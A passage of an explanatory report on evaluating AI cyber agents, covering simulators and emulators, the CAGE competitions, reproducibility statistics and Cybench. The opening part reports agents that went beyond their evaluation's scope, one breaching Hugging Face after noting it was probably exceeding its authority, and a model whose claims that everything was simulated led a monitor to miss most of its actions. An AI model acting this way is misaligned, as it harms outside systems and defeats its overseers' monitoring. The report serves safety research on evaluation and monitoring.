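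Confirming that tasks are solvable would have caught the Institute's faulty prompts and the unreachable targets in Irregular's environment. This check is less useful for a benchmark like ExploitGym, where perhaps nobody knows whether a given task has a solution. OpenAI could drop all 198 unsolved tasks, but it would lose the ones best suited to measuring a stronger model. It instead trains models to recognise a broken task and then ask for clarification or stop.

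Prompts should also state the scope of the exercise as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the description becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated. At the Institute, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI it didn't explain how they could use the internet.

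Clearer instructions would probably have helped in both places, but they can't replace a closed network. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start could have become much less effective by the time it was needed. Some of OpenAI's agents continued even after noting in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their authority.

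Live monitoring could have helped in all three cases. The Institute's general security tools detected the problem on 28 July, after three days of testing, and its staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A monitor on the evaluation itself could have raised the alarm sooner. OpenAI calculates that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor reliably caught the behaviour when tested on transcripts of Anthropic's incidents.

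Monitoring a cyber evaluation is difficult because the agent is supposed to attack something. Irregular points out that most existing tools also flag legitimate moves, and that the incidents usually began hundreds of turns into a run. The volume of messages also makes monitoring harder. The Institute's 122 runs produced more than 212,000, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

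OpenAI's experience in June showed that an alert is of little use if nobody acts on it. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

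## Simulated networks and networks of real machines

The agents in the 2026 incidents could reach outside systems because they were running commands in real software on real networks. A simulator contains neither, so it is safe and fast, and researchers train most learning-based defence agents in simulators. But a high score there shows only that a policy suits the simulator's rules. Few groups have published results on whether such policies also work on real machines.

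### Rules in place of machines

A simulator stores each host (a machine on the network) as a set of values: its operating system, the services it runs, the ports where they accept connections, its user accounts, and the access an attacker has gained. Other values record which hosts can reach each other. Together these values make up the state, and an action is a rule for changing it.

*CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the Australian simulator of that name, describes such rules. The simulator first checks an action's preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to succeed. If they hold, it applies the action's effects and returns the part of the new state that the agent could plausibly see.

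*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE 2, a competition scenario that runs on CybORG. The attacker finds a host, lists its services, exploits one of them, and then raises its access to administrator level. Once the exploit has succeeded, this last step never fails. The defender's Remove action works only until the attacker has administrator access. After that, the defender needs Restore, which always works but carries a penalty.

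Designers choose how much detail a simulator includes. Yawning Titan, a British simulator, treats the network as an abstract graph with attackers that act with set probabilities, according to Dudman and Bull (2025) in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*. CybORG tracks individual files and network connections, because actions that would fail on a real system might succeed in a less detailed model.

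### Real software in place of rules

In an emulator, the software on the machines determines what an action does. CybORG's emulator logs in to virtual machines on Amazon's cloud service, runs commands with professional security tools, and merges the output into one observation. An action can fail for reasons the designers didn't anticipate, and sometimes the output doesn't show whether it worked.

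| | Simulator | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | Changes values in memory | Runs commands on a machine |
| Speed | The fastest run thousands of networks at once on one processor | Seconds to minutes for many actions; one decision every 30 seconds in the Swedish experiment |
| Cost | Part of one ordinary computer | A virtual machine or container for each host, in every copy of the network |
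| Reset | Sets the values back | Restores or rebuilds each machine, then may wait for it to settle |
| Realism | Only what the designers wrote into the rules | Real operating systems and services, but usually with programs as users and attackers |

How long an emulator takes to reset depends on its design. In their review of earlier tools, Standen and colleagues note that DETERlab, which relied on local hardware, took a long time to reset or reconfigure. Galaxy reset quickly from snapshots but could run only one virtual machine per physical computer, while the simulator Insight could model hundreds of hosts on a single computer.

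### Training in one, testing in the other

CybORG gives its simulator and emulator a common interface so that agents can train at the simulator's speed and be tested with the emulator's realism. One set of scenario files describes the hosts, their connections and the permitted actions, and identifies the stored machine images that the emulator needs. Each action is defined as a rule for the simulator and a command for the emulator. A trained agent can move between the simulator and the emulator using the same code.

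Standen and colleagues trained 21 attacking agents in the simulator on a network of three machines, one of them the attacker's own. Each agent had up to 2,500 attempts of at most 20 actions. Every agent learned to take over the target within ten actions, and the shortest possible route took seven. The researchers then ran each agent ten times in the emulator.

The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, or 66 per cent. Almost half of the agents succeeded every time, and four never did. Occasional failures are normal when attacking real software, but the consistent failures suggested a flaw in the simulator. In one failed run, the agent left out the step that would have routed its attack around the firewall. The researchers think it had learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's observations that the emulator's lacked.

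Such a detail is a simulator artefact, a regularity that comes from how the program works and not from the network it represents. The training results did not reveal this artefact, since all 21 agents had passed in simulation.

### CAGE 2

The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, runs the CAGE competitions. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* page, the first challenge dates from August 2021 and the second, CAGE 2, from April 2022. Researchers have used CAGE 2 more than any other version.

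The defender protects a factory's network of 13 hosts, divided into three subnets. The first holds five user machines, the second holds three servers and the defender's own machine, and the third holds three operational hosts and the server that keeps the factory running. Firewalls separate the subnets, so an attacker that starts on a user machine must go through the second subnet to reach the third. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the defender's observation as 52 bits, 4 for each host.

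The defender chooses from 145 actions. Two apply to the whole network (do nothing, or monitor everything), and another eleven each apply to any one of the 13 hosts. Eight of the eleven place decoys, fake services that slow the attacker down. At each step, the defender receives

reward = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i

where h is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has administrator access, and s is the number of such servers. The value of r is 1 if the defender used Restore, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. Otherwise they are 0. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the defender can't remove the attacker from its first machine. If the attacker holds that machine, two more like it and one server, the defender scores −0.1 × 2 − 1 = −1.2 for the step. A disruption would cost another 10.

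CAGE 2 has three scripted attackers. B-line knows the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander explores, and tries to take over every host in a subnet before moving on. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender can recognise that there is no attack. Kiely and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and episode length. Over 100 steps, one leading entry had an average score of about −11 against B-line, and another about −17 against Meander. Each disruption of the operational server lowers the score by 10, so these defenders must have prevented it almost all the time.

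These results are strong, but the game leaves out much of a defender's job. In the original version, the defender can't patch a vulnerable host or disconnect one from the network. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) adds both actions and a third that reconnects the host.

### What CybORG++ repaired

CAGE 2 also contained programming errors, which Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) describe in *CybORG++*. The program treated one type of decoy as another, and the defender couldn't remove a third type once it was in place. Only certain kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty. On some hosts, attacks often didn't appear in the defender's observations. The researchers think these errors probably influenced the strategies defenders learned. For example, a defender could have learned to ignore break-ins that carried no penalty.

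CybORG++ consists of a repaired version of CAGE 2 and a lightweight rewrite called MiniCAGE. The original's design allows for future emulation, which adds complexity that slows training and makes errors harder to find. MiniCAGE removes that complexity and can run many copies of the network in parallel. In tests of four different sizes, it was about 15, 65, 950 and 800 times as fast as the original. The 950-fold speedup came from 100 parallel runs on one processor. At that speed, a month of simulation would take about 45 minutes, although the learning algorithm's calculations would take as long as before.

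Emerson and colleagues ran six attacker-defender pairings in both MiniCAGE and the original, for 500 episodes each, to check that the two behave alike. The scores matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that results carry over between the two simulators, but it can't show that either resembles a real network. MiniCAGE simplifies the defender's choices by offering one decoy action per host, which places the strongest decoy by default.

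### CAGE 4

CAGE 2 has a single defender that observes and controls the whole network, which may be impractical on a large network. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) present CAGE 4 in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as a test of whether several learned defenders can share the work.

The scenario has two deployed military networks, plus a headquarters network and a contractor's network. Each deployed network has two security zones with one defender apiece, and a fifth defender covers all the headquarters zones. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases, a planning phase followed by two missions. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that each phase restricts communication between zones differently, and that a mission can isolate the zone that carries it out.

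The attacker follows a script and starts in the contractor's network. According to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), the defenders can remove it from everywhere except that network, so they can't win outright. The attacker can also return through the simulated users, who occasionally open a harmful email or use a compromised service. Restoring a host makes it unavailable to users for a while, whereas CAGE 2 models that disruption only as a fixed penalty of 1.

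### Tools built for particular problems

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States tried to extend CAGE 2 but gave up and built their own environment, Cyberwheel. According to Hicks and colleagues, they did so because CAGE 2's network was hard to change, its attackers were inadequate, and its observations didn't scale well to larger networks. It also had no tools for visualising a run, and some of its code did nothing. The version of CybORG in CAGE 2 had no emulator, even though CybORG was originally meant to provide a common interface to a simulator and an emulator.

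*Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) describes Cyberwheel, which has both a simulator and an emulator. Users can easily change the network, rewards, observations and actions. Cyberwheel builds the defender's observations from the output of existing detection tools, so the defender receives only information that a real monitoring system could supply. The first defender its developers trained, which placed decoys, worked only in simulation.

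NASimEmu addresses a similar problem for attacking agents. Its predecessor, NASim, was only a simulator, so researchers had no direct way to check its rules. NASimEmu adds an emulator behind the same interface. Hicks and colleagues cite it as an example of good practice because its developers compared the simulated attacks with emulated ones.

CyGIL, from Canadian defence researchers, began as an emulator. Its developers later added a simulator that the system generates from data recorded in the emulator, so they do not have to write every rule by hand. However, the simulator can be reliable only for situations similar to those recorded.

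In NetSecGame, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, the attacker receives a list of the networks, hosts, services and data it has found so far. An observation with a fixed place for every host would reveal the size of the network in advance.

### The virtualisation gap

In November 2025, Hicks and colleagues held a workshop for 25 specialists on what makes a good training environment. Their paper divides the difference between an environment and a real system into two parts. The modelling gap comes from how designers turn events on a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the test network and the real one, and it would disappear only if an agent trained on a working network with real users and attackers.

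Part of the virtualisation gap concerns the network and its hosts. A simulator may leave out services that depend on each other, or let an action always succeed when in practice it would sometimes fail. Emulators reduce these differences because they run real software.

An emulator may be no better than a simulator at representing users and attackers. The Swedish experiment used real operating systems, but programs still played the users and the attacker. If simulated users are too predictable, a defender may learn to treat anything unusual as an attack. If the attackers are too simple, it may learn a defence that works only against them. Kiely and colleagues found that the most capable approach to CAGE 2 used several policies, each trained against a different attacker, and a selector that identified the attacker and chose a policy. This is sensible in a competition with two active attackers,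 but a real intruder may not behave like either.

Reinforcement learning rewards any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the simulator's rules. Such artefacts are a particular danger of simple simulators. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, by Miles, Farmer and colleagues (2024), gives an example from PrimAITE, a simulator for British defence research. A defender trained by reinforcement learning adapted to an error in the network's configuration that a rules-based defender had missed. The paper presents this as a strength, since real networks contain such errors too. But if the error exists only in the simulator, the same adaptation is useless or even harmful on the real network, and the training score doesn't show which is the case.

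Hicks and colleagues recommend checking a simple simulator against an emulator or a real network before relying on it. The check should cover the agent's observations, the available actions, how the state changes and how the rewards work. They are wary of custom simulators with a medium level of detail, which can be complicated and still fail to match a real network. They also argue that the virtualisation gap limits how well a defender can perform in practice, however good the rest of the design is. The failure of the four CybORG agents that never succeeded in the emulator is consistent with this, although Standen and colleagues also traced some failures to the emulator's interface.

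### From PrimAITE to PalisAIDE

The most ambitious public attempt to move a defender towards real systems was the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme. It ran for four years, until March 2025, with funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The programme built or supported environments at several levels of realism, so that a defender could move to more realistic ones in stages.

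Yawning Titan was the simplest. PrimAITE was more detailed, and QinetiQ, the defence company that led its development, says it models features including connections, addresses, ports, traffic, operating systems and services. Imaginary Yak, an emulator that runs on containers and virtual machines, was more realistic than either, and PalisAIDE was the most realistic. By early 2025, PalisAIDE was a full cyber range of virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025).

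In August 2024, most of the programme's research still used simulators. Its learned defenders had successfully protected networks of up to about 20 nodes, and Miles and colleagues called the move to emulated or real networks a "step change" in difficulty. One defender had already worked on a physical test network of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops, where it blocked connections during a real attack. The paper describes its response as suitable at each of the three attack stages it lists. This is encouraging, but it is too little evidence to estimate a success rate.

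Applied Data Science Partners, a London company, first showed that agents trained in PrimAITE could run in Imaginary Yak. It then worked with BMT and Frazer-Nash on a new group of defenders for PalisAIDE. Software called ARCHON connected the agents to both environments, so the engineers could move an agent between them with little extra work. QinetiQ evaluated the agents independently in PrimAITE and took the best one to PalisAIDE.

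QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) describes the test, in which both environments represented a military communications network with two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives. The evaluators measured how far the defender helped users meet those objectives, and compared this with the network's performance without an attack or a defender. They also measured the damage from attacks, how well the defender restored the network, and whether the defender did any harm when there was no attack. These comparisons would show whether a defender protects the network by making it unusable.

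Much less has been published about the results than about the method. QinetiQ reports that the comparison revealed differences in how the two environments were configured, and that more varied training could make the agents more robust. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 NATO paper by James Short, who worked on the programme at QinetiQ, as reporting "some success" in transferring the defender to the more realistic environment, but also a significant engineering challenge. QinetiQ's account gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much performance the defender lost, or whether the network did better with it than without it.

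## Making a result repeatable

A second run of the same agent in the same environment often gives a different score, so a single published score can be hard to interpret. Researchers who want a repeatable result can aim either to replay one run exactly or to repeat the result within a stated error.

In an exact replay, the agent takes the same actions, receives the same observations and ends with the same score. This helps researchers find out why a defender failed, because the failure recurs in every replay. To repeat a result within a stated error, researchers run the agent many times with new random choices and report the average with a margin of error. Another group's average should then fall within roughly the same range. Comparing two defenders requires this second kind of repeatability.

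An exactly repeatable score can still be a poor summary of the agent. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran a learned defender called KEEP on three different days and got −187.32 each time because all three runs used the same random choices. With other random choices, KEEP scored as low as −198.44.

### Where the variation comes from

Programs usually make random choices with a generator whose output looks random but is the same whenever the generator starts from the same number, called the seed. Seeds control several, but not all, of the sources of variation below.

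| Source | What can differ between runs | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions | The environment's rules or the agent's calculations, after an update or a bug fix | A pinned image |
| Starting state | Files, accounts or settings left over from an earlier run | A snapshot, or a newly built environment |
| Environment seed | The network layout and the choices of attackers and simulated users | Fix the seed and report it |
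| Policy sampling | Which action the agent picks when its policy allows several | A separate seed for the policy |
| Training seed | What the learner experiences, and so the policy it ends up with | Seed every training process, and train several times |
| Timing on real machines | The order in which programs run and messages arrive | Repeated runs; no complete control |
| Changes in a hosted language model | The model or the computers that run it | Record the version and date, or run the model locally |

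Policy sampling is an easily overlooked source of variation between runs. Many learned policies give each action a probability, such as 70 per cent for restoring a host and 30 per cent for waiting, and the agent chooses at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on identical networks can therefore differ at the first step. The attacker and the simulated users then respond to different situations, so the runs diverge further.

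Timing matters mainly in emulators and on real networks. As Hicks and colleagues explain, a modern operating system runs hundreds of processes at once, and messages between machines can arrive out of order or not at all. A random seed does not control the order in which messages arrive, so an experimenter using real machines can rarely replay a run exactly and has to repeat it enough times to estimate the error.

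### Images, snapshots and step records

In a pinned image, every software component has a fixed version. Rice and colleagues needed separate images for KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the second defender they studied, because the two require incompatible software. They also had to fix the versions of two components that neither defender's published code specifies. An essential library won't load without the right version of one of them.

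Specifying the version also matters when the environment has errors, like those that Emerson and colleagues repaired in CAGE 2. If a paper names only "CAGE 2", readers can't tell whether its score comes from the original or the repaired version.

An image doesn't control random choices. When Rice and colleagues ran one two-episode test twice with the same environment seed, KEEP scored −196.5 and then −181. After they changed the test script to seed the policy as well, the test gave identical scores on two computers with different processors.

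A snapshot controls the starting state but not what happens afterwards. In a simulator, the environment seed usually determines which network a reset produces.

Copying a starting state can also make a test too repetitive. KEEP's evaluation script can spread 100 episodes over several parallel workers, but it gives them copies of only a few environments. With 12 workers, the 100 episodes use at most 12 different environments. If the user also sets a seed, all 100 start from the same scenario. The resulting average would look precise but be weak evidence of performance on other networks. Rice and colleagues know of no published score that was affected.

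A step record stores what happened at each step, ideally including the agent's observation, its action, the reward and the true state of the network. Other researchers can use it to recalculate the score and find the step at which two runs diverged, although it doesn't make a run repeatable. The standard CAGE 4 record contains actions, observations and the total score of each episode, but not the reward at each step or the true state, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular decision was right.

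Rice and colleagues kept a fuller record but at first misread it. They wanted to know how often KEEP restored a host that an attacker really held, but their software saved the true state after each step, when a successful restoration had already removed the attacker. Successful restorations were therefore counted as mistakes, and KEEP appeared to be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Using the state from before the step raised the figure to 45.6 per cent. A step record therefore has to specify when it captures each value.

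Their published materials allow three levels of checking. Anyone can recalculate the paper's numbers from the step records without running the simulator, or use the images and trained policies to repeat the evaluations and get the same scores. They can also retrain a defender, but this takes days of processor time for each training seed. The Swedish group's logs allow only recalculation.

### The audit of CAGE 4

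Rice and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology published their audit of CAGE 4 in November 2026. CAGE 4 is a simulated contest in which five defending agents share a network. The audit also covers KEEP and H-MARL Expert, two learned defenders that other researchers commonly use for comparison. KEEP represents the network as a graph of connected hosts. H-MARL Expert is hierarchical, with sub-policies for different parts of the job.

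KEEP and H-MARL Expert became reference defenders because their code and trained policies are public. KEEP finished fifth of 14 in the competition, but the four entries above it released neither code nor policies, so outsiders can't check them. H-MARL Expert appeared after the competition, and its published score would have placed it third.

In most tests, each defender played 100 episodes of 500 steps, using environment seeds 0 to 99. The researchers first tried to reproduce the published scores, using four seeds per defender. For KEEP they changed only the policy's seed, while for H-MARL Expert they followed its developers' method, which also changes the environment's seed.

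| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

Both published scores fall within the intervals, so the results are repeatable in the statistical sense. For comparison, a defender that does nothing scores about −6,593. The audit found other problems, including that the simulator penalises actions it discards, but these don't prevent the scores from being reproduced.

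The intervals are about 20 points wide, however, and the top two entries in the competition scored −113.81 and −118.46, just 4.65 points apart.

### What 100 episodes can resolve

The competition's evaluation script seeds the environment but not the policy, so each leaderboard score depends partly on chance. The four KEEP averages behind the reproduced score were −187.32, −196.09, −198.44 and −183.51, all from the same policy in the same 100 starting scenarios. The highest and lowest are 14.9 points apart, more than three times the gap between the competition's top two scores.

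Counting wins doesn't remove the problem. In the pair with the 14.9-point gap, the better set of runs won only 52 of the 100 episodes. In another pair, one set won 66, which would have been a significant difference under a standard statistical test even though the two policies were identical.

Rice and colleagues estimated how much of the variation came from the policy's random sampling. They compared scores from the same scenario under different policy seeds, and then compared the averages of different scenarios. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 59.39 points within a scenario and 21.03 between scenarios. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the policy's share is

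59.39² ÷ (59.39² + 21.03²) = 3,527 ÷ 3,969 ≈ 88.9%

This share includes the responses of the attacker and users to the policy's choices. It is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 71.6 to 99.8 per cent, because a few episodes varied far more than the rest. Without the five most variable episodes, the share falls to 72 per cent, which is still most of the variation.

The same figures show how precise an average over 100 episodes is. The total variance of 3,969 corresponds to a standard deviation of 63 points for a single episode. The standard error, which measures how much an average would vary if someone repeated the whole test, is

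63 ÷ √100 = 6.3 points

A 95 per cent margin is about 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 12 points either side of the average. When two defenders are compared, both averages contain errors, which combine as

√(6.3² + 6.3²) ≈ 8.9 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 17.5 points. If two defenders' scores vary as much as KEEP's, a smaller gap between them could easily be chance. KEEP and H-MARL Expert are about 60 points apart, so the test separates them clearly. It can't separate the top two entries, assuming their scores also vary about as much as KEEP's, and nobody outside the two teams can check that assumption by running the entries.

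More episodes would help, but halving the error takes four times as many. By the same calculation, a 4.65-point gap would reach the edge of the 95 per cent margin at about 1,400 episodes per defender, and a comparison of that size would still miss a true 4.65-point gap about half the time. The CAGE 2 leaderboard did better, with 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and episode length, a stated seed and a 95 per cent confidence interval.

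Testing both defenders in the same scenarios, a common way to reduce error, lowers the standard error of the difference only from 8.9 points to about 8.4. It removes the variation between scenarios, but most of the error comes from the policies' own sampling, so the researchers have to run each policy with several seeds.

Making the policy always choose its most probable action, instead of sampling, makes the test more repeatable. But KEEP scored −552.22 this way, almost three times its usual loss, because its random choices are part of how it defends the network. The test then measures a much worse defender.

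### Training the same defender again

Repeating an evaluation shows how well one trained policy performs. Researchers have to retrain the defender with different seeds to find out whether the training method reliably produces policies that good.

The training program released with KEEP makes results hard to repeat. It gives all 25 training environments the same seed, so they start with the same network layout. It then copies the original environments at every update, so the same starting scenarios recur. But the processes that choose the defender's actions have no fixed seed, so two training runs with identical settings still diverge. Because of a separate fault, the learner reads only five of the 25 episodes collected for each update.

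The program also builds a smaller neural network than the one in KEEP's released policy, and the published code doesn't link that policy to a particular training run. Rice and colleagues therefore can't say how KEEP's developers produced the released policy.

They corrected the network size, seeded the training processes and provided new layouts at each update. They still gave the learner five episodes per update but didn't generate the other 20. They then trained KEEP from scratch with each of three seeds for 2,000 updates, the point at which improvement stops according to a comment in the code. The resulting policies averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, each over four sets of 100 episodes.

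One of the three runs matched the released policy, so the published score is attainable. But the best and worst scores were 126.7 points apart, far more than the 22.5-point width of the interval for the released policy. Two runs were still improving when training ended, so some of the gap may reflect how quickly they learned. Three runs are also too few to estimate the typical result with any precision.

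Further tests suggest that the faults matter, though they don't explain everything. With the seed that had produced −316.72, training on a single layout gave −387.12, and using all 25 episodes in each update gave −254.45 after the same total number of episodes. With a second seed, using all the episodes made no clear difference.

Another group had already retrained KEEP and reported a score of −202.34. That is within the interval for the released policy, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the group tested a new policy or got a different score from the old one through random variation.

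Most research on learned agents for cybersecurity doesn't deal with this variation adequately. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers and found that 38 didn't discuss multiple training runs or the variation between them, and another six did so only partially. They recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. In their example on MiniCAGE, they trained 20 agents with each of four groups of settings. Partway through training, a single agent at the top of one group's range would have made those settings look second best, although their average was lower.

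Retraining takes a lot of compute, which helps explain why researchers rarely do it. A paper that tests one trained policy can support a claim about that policy, but the policy's score doesn't show that one training method is better than another.

### A checklist for published scores

Rice and colleagues also examined five published sets of comparisons, including the competition's leaderboard, and found that none gave enough information to show that its scores were comparable. They propose that every published score come with five disclosures:

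1. **Artifact.** Identify the trained policy by its file size and a digital fingerprint, give the code version, and say whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy.
2. **Sampling and spread.** State whether the policy chose actions at random or always took the most probable one. Give the environment seeds, policy seeds and number of episodes, and explain what any margin of error measures.
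3. **Criterion and scenario.** Explain what was scored, by which rule and in which scenario. If the score is the share of actions that were correct, say how correctness was decided.
4. **Adversary.** Name the attacking agent, since the result may not hold against another.
5. **Counting.** Say whether action counts refer to actions requested or carried out, and where the counts come from. Give the number of restorations requested and completed per episode, and say whether the simulator charged for every agent's actions.

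The second disclosure would prevent a common misreading of error margins. One published comparison gives KEEP's score with a margin of ±1.42, the spread between the averages of three 500-episode runs. Other papers use the same symbol for the spread between single episodes, which for KEEP ranged from about 49 to 83 points. A reader who doesn't know the difference could wrongly conclude that one defender is far more consistent than another.

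The first four disclosures follow existing advice for reinforcement learning and would apply to almost any simulator. The fifth is mainly for simulators in which actions take several steps. Most of this information fits in a paragraph, but reporting the true state of the network and the reward at each step requires a better record than CAGE 4 provides.

### What carries over to language-model agents

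Pinned images and snapshots work just as well when a language model chooses the commands. An evaluator can give every run the same software, files and hidden flag, and keep a transcript of each command and its output. Environment seeds also work where the scenario has random parts. Policy seeds are much less reliable, and evaluators usually can't retrain the model.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice the output often varies.

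Much of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Rounding differences could change the output even without random sampling, because they can reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable tokens.

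A seed doesn't control the batch size, which on a hosted service depends on how many other customers are using the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sent OpenAI's service thousands of requests with fixed seeds and found that outputs differed at only a few token positions. Such differences may be harmless in a chat, but one different token in a command can change the target machine's reply, and the agent then bases every later decision on different information.

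Evaluators who run an open model on their own computers have more control. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, modified an open model's calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. The model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but generated text considerably more slowly. This makes only the model repeatable. If a command's output includes the time of day, or a connection fails in one run, the model receives a different input and may act differently.

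The fingerprint in the audit's first disclosure works for open models but not for most hosted ones, because outsiders can't get their files. A model's name is a weak substitute because providers may change the model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. The evaluator can record the exact version offered and the dates of the runs, but may not be able to repeat the test after the provider withdraws that version.

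In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) suggest using recorded tool outputs to keep the agent's environment fixed. This helps an engineer study one decision, because the model can receive the same information again. It is less useful for replaying a whole intrusion. If the agent issues a command that wasn't in the original run, there is no recorded output to return, and the evaluator needs the live environment.

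Repeated runs are therefore at least as important for language-model agents as for learned defenders. The largest study of the question, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), ran three models ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks, with two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, making 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reliably reduce the spread, and runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

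The variation is easier to see in individual tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks changed between success and failure when the researchers repeated the same first attempt at temperature 0. Many of these changes cancel out in an average over hundreds of tasks. Such changes matter more in cyber ranges, where a benchmark may contain only a few large scenarios.

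Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's ability, much as removing random choices weakened KEEP. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4 per cent at a temperature of 0, while another showed no clear difference. An evaluator should therefore test an agent with the settings it will run with in practice, and accept that the scores will vary.

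Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs, and reporting both how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts and how often it succeeds in all of them. One agent with an average success rate of 34.4 per cent succeeded at least once in five attempts 52.9 per cent of the time, and in all five 15.5 per cent of the time. The first measure matters more for an attacking agent that can keep trying, and the second for a defending agent that has to work every time.

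A success rate measured over a few runs is very uncertain. If an attacking agent retrieves the flag in five of ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 19 to 81 per cent. Ten runs can show that an attack is possible, but they are too few to detect a slight improvement from an old model to a new one.

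## Fixed test suites and generated scenarios

Repeating a test shows how reliably an agent handles that test's scenarios, but not how well it would handle others. Evaluators can take scenarios from a fixed suite, which gives every agent the same tasks, or from a generator, a program that builds new scenarios from a set of rules. Scores from a fixed suite are easy to compare until the tasks become too easy for agents or agents learn the answers. Generated scenarios can stay useful longer, but they need more checking and their scores are harder to compare.

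### What a fixed suite offers

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known fixed suite for language-model agents. It contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover six areas, including web security and cryptography. In each task, the agent gets a description and starter files, and runs commands on a machine with security tools installed.

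Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This measure doesn't depend on the designers' opinion, and it predicted the early results well. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

Many published competition tasks no longer build or can't be solved, partly because they depend on many files and servers. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a solution script for every task, and an automated process runs the scripts to check that the tasks still work.

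A fixed suite lets a laboratory compare a new model with an old one without rerunning the old one. Researchers can also study individual tasks. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes the scores of eight early models on each of Cybench's 40 tasks, including one called SOP that has a solve rate of zero. Tasks that every model fails or every model solves don't help to rank the models.

### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

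Scores on Cybench have since risen from very low towards the maximum. The best model in the first tests solved 7 of the 40 tasks. A year later, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) included most of the tasks in a larger collection of cyber tests. The highest scores come from Anthropic's system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

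| Published | Model | Score | Tasks run | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 40 | Zhang and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 35 | Sanz-Gómez and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 37 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 37 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 37 | Anthropic |
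| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 35 | Anthropic |

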